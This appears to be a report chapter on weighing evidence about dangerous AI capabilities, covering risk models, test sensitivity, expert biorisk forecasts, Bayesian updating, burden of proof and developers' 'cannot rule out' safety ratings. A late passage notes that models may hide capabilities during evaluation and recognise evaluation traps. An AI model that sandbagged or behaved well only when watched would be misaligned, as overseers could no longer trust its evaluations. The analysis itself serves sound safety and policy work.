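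Critics object that multiplying guesses produces falsely precise estimates. Righetti reports a long dispute about whether such models are suited to terrorism at all. Attacks are so rare that past data can barely test the forecasts, and experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) responds to the objection about precision by having assessors choose broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. This makes the uncertainty harder to overlook, but assessors can still choose the wrong band.

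*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper objection, that assigning probabilities requires a list of what could go wrong, and many possible harms from advanced AI aren't on anyone's list. A risk model covers only the routes its builders thought of, so a low total risk may mean that they missed some. The paper proposes that one group keep writing detailed catastrophe scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate their probabilities and costs. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, the government had them estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta.

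The best argument for numerical estimates is that they show where people disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may have nothing further to discuss, but if one gives a particular step a 5% chance of success and the other gives it 50%, they can look for evidence about that step. Numerical estimates can also be shown to be wrong. As Murray and colleagues point out, if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses don't change, its builders have a discrepancy to investigate.

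Comparisons between scenarios are more trustworthy than estimates of absolute risk. Righetti uses the same 20% chance that an attack grows into an epidemic with and without the AI. If the true figure is 5%, both risks are four times too high, but their ratio is unchanged. His model therefore provides better support for the claim that this AI would raise the risk several-fold than for the yearly risk estimate of 1.0%. The ratio is little help to a regulator whose rule sets a maximum yearly risk, because applying the rule requires the absolute figure, which has a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%.

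In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks. In seven, the estimated harm was higher with the AI of the time than without it, but they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in one of the scenarios, and the team also had language models act as experts. The language models gave lower estimates of total risk than the human experts did, and their estimates were less uncertain, particularly for more capable AI. Any range based on them may therefore be too narrow.

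### When tests miss a crossed threshold

Trend lines and risk models both rely on test results, so they inherit any gaps in the tests. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* puts danger on a single scale and gives the tests a sensitivity, r, at each level. If a model's true level is y and the danger threshold is y*, the probability that no test reveals the crossing is

P(missed) = e^(−R)

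where R is the total sensitivity between y* and y (the integral of r over that range).

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5 and sensitivity is 0.5 everywhere. For a model at level 10, R is 0.5 × 5, or 2.5, and the chance of a miss is 8%. If evaluators have built few tests for the highest dangers, sensitivity might fall to 0.1 above level 6. R is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4, or 0.9, and the chance of a miss is 41%. Raising the threshold to 8, where tests are sparse, increases that chance to 82%.

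In the paper's version of the first two cases, the average delay before the tests detect a crossing falls from 1.5 units of AI progress to 1.27 when the high-level tests become less sensitive. The average falls because it includes only detected crossings and the weaker tests miss many of the late ones altogether, so the shorter delay is not an improvement.

If evaluators instead move the tests to the top of the scale, they eventually notice the crossing but have little warning, because they weren't tracking the rise towards it. The paper recommends dividing resources between tests near the current level and harder ones.

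These percentages are illustrative. The paper assumes that all dangers fit on one scale and that tests never give false alarms, and it says that estimating the sensitivity of real evaluations would be difficult. But its main result still matters for choosing between trajectories, because having few tests at the top of the scale makes measured capability level off even when true capability keeps rising. A flattening curve is therefore weak evidence of a plateau unless evaluators can show that the tests would have detected further growth.

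### Expert forecasts as evidence

When tests and models can't establish how likely a disaster is, researchers often ask experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

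The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, but at 0.4% if, in that same scenario, companies protected their models against misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

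Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched them as of April 2025.

The experts may have expected a model that passed the test to have other abilities too, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. If o3 passed without those abilities, its score was less alarming than they had supposed, so their forecast after it passed was not necessarily 1.5%.

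A later survey gives some support to this. After the o3 result, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people, including 30 superforecasters, about the laboratory trial of novices and a similar outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate of the risk was again 0.3% before they saw the trial's results. It showed no sign of a jump to 1.5%, though this was a different group and some of them may not have known about o3.

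Experts in the first survey underestimated AI, expecting it to pass a written test later than it did, while most people in the second overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. The median virologist expected 40% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks and the median superforecaster expected 16%, but only 5.2% did. Knowing the subject didn't make forecasts more accurate here, although the groups were too small to establish that superforecasters are generally better.

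A median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. In the second survey, a quarter of these initial forecasts of outbreak risk were below 0.005% and a quarter were above 1%, a 200-fold difference. Waiting to see whether outbreaks occur won't settle this disagreement soon. The probability of ten years without an outbreak would be 97% if the yearly risk were 0.3% and 86% if it were 1.5%, so ten such years would favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.13. Forecasts of disasters are most useful when the same people also forecast things that happen sooner, such as trial results and benchmark scores, so that anyone can check how accurate they have been.

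### Checks that discriminate between models

One check that separates good projections from bad ones, even with few data, is to compare the stated error rate with the actual one. If a forecaster publishes ten 90% ranges and only six contain the true value, the forecaster is probably overconfident. If the errors are independent, accurate 90% ranges would contain six or fewer of the ten true values only about 1.3% of the time. Ho and colleagues similarly used simulations of steady progress to check an alarm for acceleration.

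A test on held-out data is most informative when the gap between the fitted and held-out data resembles the gap in the real forecast. For a claim about 2028, that means fitting the curves to models released up to 2024 and scoring them on models from 2026, a longer gap than the six months in Epoch AI's test. For a claim about a billion prompts, a successful forecast from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 is encouraging but covers only two of the six orders of magnitude between 1,000 and a billion.

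Researchers can also publish forecasts from rival statistical models before new results arrive. In the example of nine AI models, suppose the best-fitting bend is one standard error from zero. The data then favour the bent curve over the straight line by a factor of only about 1.6. Because the two forecasts diverge quickly, a new result exactly on one of them would favour it by about 4 to 1 after six months and 200 to 1 after a year. One new AI model might therefore be enough to show which forecast is better, provided that both were fixed in advance and the tests are hard enough to measure the new model's capability.

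## Combining evidence and setting the burden of proof

When forecasters fix rival predictions in advance, a new result can favour one of them by a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 or 200 to 1. For a dangerous-capability claim, this ratio is the probability of a result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Analysts can use these ratios to combine evidence from test runs, trials, trends and incidents into one judgment.

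Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% probability that a model can guide novices through making a pathogen, or odds of 1 to 9. A test then gives a positive result that would occur 50% of the time if the claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 5, so the odds become 5 to 9 and the probability rises to 36%. A second, independent result of the same strength raises the odds to 25 to 9 and the probability to 74%.

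### When results share their errors

If the second result only repeats the first, the probability stays at 36%. This happens when a newspaper reports a developer's own test, or when a second team scores the same transcripts with the same faulty grader. Most pairs of results are partly dependent. For these, the second likelihood ratio is the probability of the second result given the first if the claim is true, divided by the same probability if the claim is false.

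The table assumes that the second result sometimes copies the first and is otherwise independent.

| Chance that the second result is a copy | Likelihood ratio of the second result | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 74% |
| 20% | 2.1 | 54% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 43% |
| 100% | 1 | 36% |

If there is a 20% chance that the second test just copies the first result, the second result adds only about half as much evidence as it would if the tests were independent. When the claim is false, an independent test has only a 10% chance of another positive result, so a second positive is more likely to be a copied error than a new one. Ten benchmarks that share a grader and a prompt may therefore provide little more evidence than one. Combining a laboratory trial with usage logs adds more, because they are likely to go wrong in different ways.

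### Correct reasoning from different starting points

In the 2025 laboratory trial of novices, 4 people with AI and 5 without it finished. People can agree on this evidence and still disagree about the claim. Given nine finishers in total, that split is almost three times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the success rate from 6.6%, and about 100 times as likely as if it raised the rate fivefold.

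Suppose two people are choosing only between "no difference" and "doubled". One starts with a 20% probability of a doubling and the other with 80%. After the trial, they should be at about 8% and 59%. Both have updated correctly, but the second person still thinks a doubling is more likely than not. Four more independent trials with equally strong results would be needed to bring that person below 5%.

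Stott, Karoly and Zwiers (2017), in *Is the choice of statistical paradigm critical in extreme event attribution studies?*, argue that Bayesian analysis may have little relevance when people strongly dispute the prior, unless the evidence is strong enough to overwhelm it. This is a good reason not to publish a single final probability as if it settled the matter, but a weaker objection to publishing the likelihood ratio, which readers can apply to their own priors.

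They also warn against using a general trend as the prior for a particular case. For example, a warmer atmosphere is expected to bring heavier extreme rain globally, but winter rainfall in southwest Australia has declined. Similarly, the general improvement of AI models is weak evidence about whether a particular model can teach a novice one laboratory technique.

People can disagree about the likelihood ratio too. Someone who thinks the novices used AI badly will consider the trial's result fairly probable even if the models could have helped a lot. This disagreement is easier to resolve than one about priors, since researchers can repeat the trial with better-trained participants.

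### When acting is worthwhile

Let p be the probability that the claim is true, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. Acting is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. The resemblance to the usual 5% significance level is a coincidence, because this threshold applies to the probability that the claim is true and changes with the relative harm of the two errors.

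M includes only the harm that acting would prevent. If the proposed safeguards would stop half as much harm, M falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold rises to 9%.

The threshold also indicates which tests are worth running before a decision. If the probability is 10% and the threshold is 5%, the developer should already act. A negative result on the test described earlier would lower the probability only to 5.8%, so running it once could not change the decision. Two independent negative results could change it, because they would lower the probability to 3.3%, below the threshold.

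Whether to act on a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. If a claim has a 6% probability of being true, a developer can add safeguards and still say that the claim is probably false without contradicting itself. The safeguards are therefore not an admission that the claim is true, and the developer's doubts don't justify leaving them out.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether scientists can leave the decision to others. In the 1950s, Richard Rudner argued that scientists who accept or reject a hypothesis must weigh the harm of each possible error. Richard Jeffrey replied that they could avoid this by reporting only probabilities (Winsberg, Oreskes and Lloyd, *Severe Weather Event Attribution*, 2019).

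Winsberg and colleagues doubt that reporting probabilities fully avoids the problem. In their example, a forecaster believes the chance of rain is between 50% and 75%. If forced to give one number, the forecaster partly decides whether the client takes an umbrella. Giving the whole range avoids this but is less informative, and how much precision to give up for confidence is itself a value judgment. An evaluator who puts a danger at 2% to 30% has the same difficulty when the threshold is 5%. An evaluator who reports only 10% makes the decision for the reader, and one who reports the full range leaves it to someone else.

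### Eleven experts, two standards

*Tropical Cyclones and Climate Change Assessment* (Knutson, Camargo and colleagues, 2019) gives an unusually clear example of how conclusions depend on which error people want to avoid. Eleven experts judged the same evidence on hurricanes and other tropical cyclones by two standards.

The experts guarded against false alarms by asking whether natural variability was highly unlikely to have produced a change, typically requiring a p-value below 0.05. To avoid misses, they relaxed that threshold to about 0.1 and asked whether the balance of evidence favoured a detectable change. They also asked whether it was more than 50% likely that people had contributed to the change.

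| Claimed change | Guarding against false alarms | Guarding against misses: detectable | Guarding against misses: people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storms in the northwest Pacific peak farther north | Low to medium confidence | 11 of 11 agree | 9 of 11 |
| The strongest storms have become more intense worldwide | Low confidence | 10 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Storms move more slowly worldwide | Low confidence | 8 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
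| Fewer severe storms hit eastern Australia | Not detected | 9 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Moderately large storm surges have become more common in the US | Low confidence | 2 of 11 | 2 of 11 |

Readers could interpret the same experts correctly and still reach different conclusions, depending on which columns of results they saw. They would conclude from the first column alone that scientists had found very little, but from the last two alone that people were already changing tropical storms in several ways. Knutson and colleagues acknowledge that the looser statements have "substantial potential for being false alarms", but think these statements may be useful to people such as coastal infrastructure planners.

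Some claims still failed under the looser standard. Only two experts accepted the claim about storm surges, and only one thought that people had contributed to the slowdown. This is some reassurance that guarding against misses does not mean accepting every claim that sounds alarming.

Eight votes out of 11 don't mean a claim has a 73% chance of being true, because the experts had read the same studies and could share the same mistakes. The looser standard changed both the p-value and the question, so the votes don't show how much each change mattered.

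The strict results were partly predictable. Knutson and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take about six decades to detect a 10% increase per decade in the frequency of the strongest Atlantic hurricanes. With a shorter record, researchers would probably fail to detect the increase whether or not it was happening, so the likelihood ratio for that failure would be close to 1.

The experts could also attribute an event partly to human influence without having detected a trend. Relying on climate models, six of the 11 judged that human influence had probably contributed to the busy 2014 storm season near Hawaii, although none thought that the balance of evidence showed a long-term increase there. Similarly, an investigator could conclude from logs that AI contributed to one intrusion even if national records showed no detectable rise in intrusions.

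### What a looser standard does to credibility

Lloyd and Oreskes (2018), whose argument Winsberg and colleagues restate, object that climate scientists often warn about the harm from wrongly attributing an extreme event to climate change, but say much less about the harm from wrongly concluding that climate change played no part.

Lloyd and Oreskes mainly criticize Myles Allen, who argued in 2011 that missing a real effect does little harm to climate scientists as a group, whereas a false positive damages their reputation. Lloyd and Oreskes reply that the people most at risk are those whom floods and storms may hurt. They also dispute Allen's claim about reputations, since scientists can lose credibility by failing to warn of something important.

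Allen (2011), in *In defense of the traditional null hypothesis*, calls a proposal to reverse the burden of proof misguided, and a rival proposal to abandon hypothesis tests even worse. He points out that human influence makes some weather events more likely and others less likely, so a default assumption that it contributed to any given event would sometimes get the direction of the effect wrong. The same objection applies to assuming that AI made every cyberattack worse, because AI can help defenders as well as attackers.

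Credibility matters to the public as well as to scientists, because people who have heard many false alarms may ignore a true one. If an evaluator raises alarms about claims that each have a 5% probability of being true, 19 of every 20 alarms will be false on average. If the claims are independent, the chance that the first five alarms are all false is 77%.

Damage to credibility belongs in F, the loss from a false alarm. If it triples F from 1 to 3, and the loss from a miss stays at 20, the action threshold rises from 5% to 13%. This is a good reason to raise the threshold, but not to the level of proof that scientists use for a discovery. Describing a weak claim as weak also protects credibility, because "we can't exclude this" is still accurate if the danger turns out not to exist.

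Civil courts usually apply a different standard, "more likely than not". In *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*, Lloyd, Oreskes and colleagues (2021) recommend that the IPCC use this standard more often. They acknowledge that doing so would produce more false positives, and say the right standard depends on how people will use the finding.

In the action formula, the threshold is 50% when both errors are equally harmful. That may suit a lawsuit between two parties, where a wrong verdict either way leaves one of them without money they should have, but it doesn't suit a decision to prevent a catastrophe. Lloyd and colleagues cite a British ruling that the seriousness of the consequences should make no difference to the standard of proof in civil cases, whereas in the formula the consequences largely determine the threshold. If missing a real danger were 20 times as harmful as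 acting on a false alarm, even the looser standard for tropical cyclones would be ten times too strict.

Lloyd and colleagues also compare the courts' 50% standard with a scientific standard of 95%, but the two numbers measure different things. A p-value of 0.05 does not make a claim 95% likely to be true. If a claim initially has a 10% probability of being true, a positive result from a study with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate raises that probability to 64%.

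Stott and colleagues argue that neither null hypothesis is better in every case, because users of a finding have different losses. In their two examples, the burden falls on whoever wants an exception to the existing policy. A regional planner seeking scarce money for flood defences might have to show that climate change has raised the local risk. If a government has already decided that every region should adapt, a region that wants to opt out might have to show that its risk has not risen significantly.

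### Two standards in a system card

A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, could report its conclusions under two standards, as the cyclone experts did. It would also need to state what the evidence rules out, because "not shown" can describe both a claim that the data contradict and a claim that the data barely test. The table applies this approach to results already discussed.

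| Claim | Shown by the strict standard? | More likely than not? | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The later Mythos Preview is better at The Last Ones than the earlier one | No (p = 0.37) | Yes | No |
| AI access doubled novices' success in the 2025 biology trial | No | Depends on the prior | No |
| AI access multiplied their success by five | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's models have been improving at least twice as fast as before | No (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | About even | No |

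All four claims fail the strict standard, but some should reassure a reader more than others. If a card included only the phrase "no significant uplift", a reader could not tell a result that failed to show a doubling from one that ruled out a fivefold increase.

Knutson and colleagues also published each expert's opinion on each statement. A developer could do the same for its evaluators, and list outside evaluators separately. That would show whether the conclusion depended on people whose employer wanted to release the model. The developer would have to write the claims and thresholds before testing, so that nobody could choose a more convenient standard afterwards.

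### "Cannot rule out" as a shift in the burden of proof

AI companies already use a looser standard than "more likely than not" in some safety decisions. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger safeguards, which included classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tighter protection against theft of the model. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic said it had not determined that the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

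That July, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In February 2026, it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber capability.

Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). OpenAI paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, it declared Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

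Weak evidence leaves a model without extra safeguards under an ordinary burden of proof, but keeps the safeguards in place under a "cannot rule out" rule, which works like a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous. The rule also gives a developer that wants to remove the safeguards a reason to pay for a better trial, because a trial too small to find anything no longer helps to clear the model.

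But the rule can also discourage testing. A developer that accepts a "High" rating as a precaution may stop measuring how far above the threshold the model is, even though the right safeguards may depend on that margin. The developer can also act on the label without saying how likely it thinks the danger is.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to every model, because no number of failed runs brings the upper bound on a success rate to zero. The rule needs a stated threshold, either a probability or an effect size, below which the danger counts as ruled out. The action formula can give the probability if the developer states its costs. Without a stated threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the company treated two models consistently.

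*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting thresholds with a safety margin for uncertainty in both the risk and the safeguards. If a fivefold uplift would be intolerable, for example, a developer might act at 2.5-fold. Judging by Anthropic's trial of written plans, Claude Opus 4 would have been at that lower limit. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that favour safety when data are limited. But a margin makes false alarms more common, so its size should depend on how much harm they do. Refusing a legitimate vaccine researcher does real harm, even if much less than a successful attack would.

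In the Astra case, the precaution came 25 days before a formal finding. A single case can't show how often such warnings are correct. Companies could publish whether they later confirmed, lifted or never resolved each "cannot rule out" rating. If they almost never lift one, either the warnings are very accurate or the ratings are too hard to lift.

### What could lift a precautionary rating

Suppose the evidence has raised the probability of a dangerous capability to 36%, and the developer's threshold for acting is 5%. To remove the rating, the developer needs new evidence that is at least 11 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. A negative result on the test in the first example is only 1.8 times as likely, so the developer would need five independent negative results. Fewer could be enough with a test that almost every dangerous model would pass.

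Doubts about elicitation can keep the rating in place no matter how many runs fail. With a 10% chance that poor elicitation hides the capability completely, the probability that the model has the capability would never fall below about 5.3%.

For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or one trained specifically on the dangerous task. If evaluators still failed at the task, attackers with the ordinary model would probably fail too. But this argument depends on keeping the model secure, because an attacker who stole it could train it the same way. The case for lifting the rating therefore includes evidence about the company's security. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download can't use this argument.

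Ratings for models acting on their own are harder to raise. Extra training may reveal a capability a model has been hiding, but Barnett and Thiergart note that this requires examples of success, which people can't supply for abilities beyond their own. Evaluators can also set traps in which a model seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved. Misbehaviour is strong evidence of danger, but good behaviour is much weaker evidence of safety, because the model may have recognised the trap.

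A trial of novices that passed an equivalence test could help remove a biological rating. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders might reduce the harm enough to justify lighter safeguards, but it would not change what the model can do, so a rating based on capability should stay the same.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments must also decide what to do while the evidence is weak. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should rest on a scientific understanding of AI's risks, which is still limited. They want researchers to establish how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing technology. They also want governments to support that work and require more transparency. On this view, acting on poorly understood risks could impose large burdens without reducing the danger.

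Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of evidence can become an excuse for delay, as it did for tobacco companies. They add that the available evidence is biased, because companies control much of the information about their systems and because familiar, measurable harms are easier to document than unprecedented ones. They therefore want governments to start by adopting rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and report risks, without first demanding proof of harm.

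The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, since both want policy that produces better evidence. It is harder to decide what governments should do before they have that evidence, and the action formula gives a different threshold for each rule. Suppose stronger safeguards cost 1 if they prove unnecessary and prevent harm worth 20, which puts their threshold at about 5%. A reporting requirement that costs a tenth as much and prevents half as much harm would have a threshold of 1%. A halt to development that costs 10 and prevents harm worth 20 would have a threshold of 33%. Someone who thinks a danger is 10% likely should then support the reporting requirement and the safeguards but oppose the halt.

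These figures are invented, and opponents could dispute them as fiercely as the risk. A small company may find a reporting requirement expensive, and a halt could be worth far more if it prevented an irreversible catastrophe. But stating the figures shows whether two people disagree about the evidence or about how bad each error would be. Another study might be justified if they disagree about the evidence, but it would do little to resolve a disagreement about how bad the errors are.

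Scientific agreement may also take longer to reach than the decision allows. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) attributes the lack of stable consensus to the pace of technological change. It distinguishes problems on which experts disagree from those where companies fail to apply practices that experts already accept. More research could help with the disagreements, but companies' failure to apply accepted practices is not a reason to postpone rules.

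### Declaring and justifying assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose requiring developers to state the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that they have considered every important route to harm, and to defend them as part of the argument that a model is safe. A regulator could then examine the weakest assumption instead of accepting a single pass or fail.

Barnett and Thiergart would also require developers to halt development if the tests found unacceptable danger or if the developers couldn't adequately justify the assumptions. This burden is very heavy, since Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions cannot be well justified at present. The rule might stop development even when most experts thought the probability of danger was low.

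A graduated version would scale the response to the size of the weakness in the evidence. Suppose a developer estimates a 3% probability that its model could help novices make a pathogen, assuming its tests included every important route. When asked to justify that assumption, it concludes that there is a 20% chance it missed a route, in which case the probability would be 15%. The overall probability is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 15% = 5.4%, which is above the 5% threshold for stronger safeguards but well below the 33% threshold for a halt.
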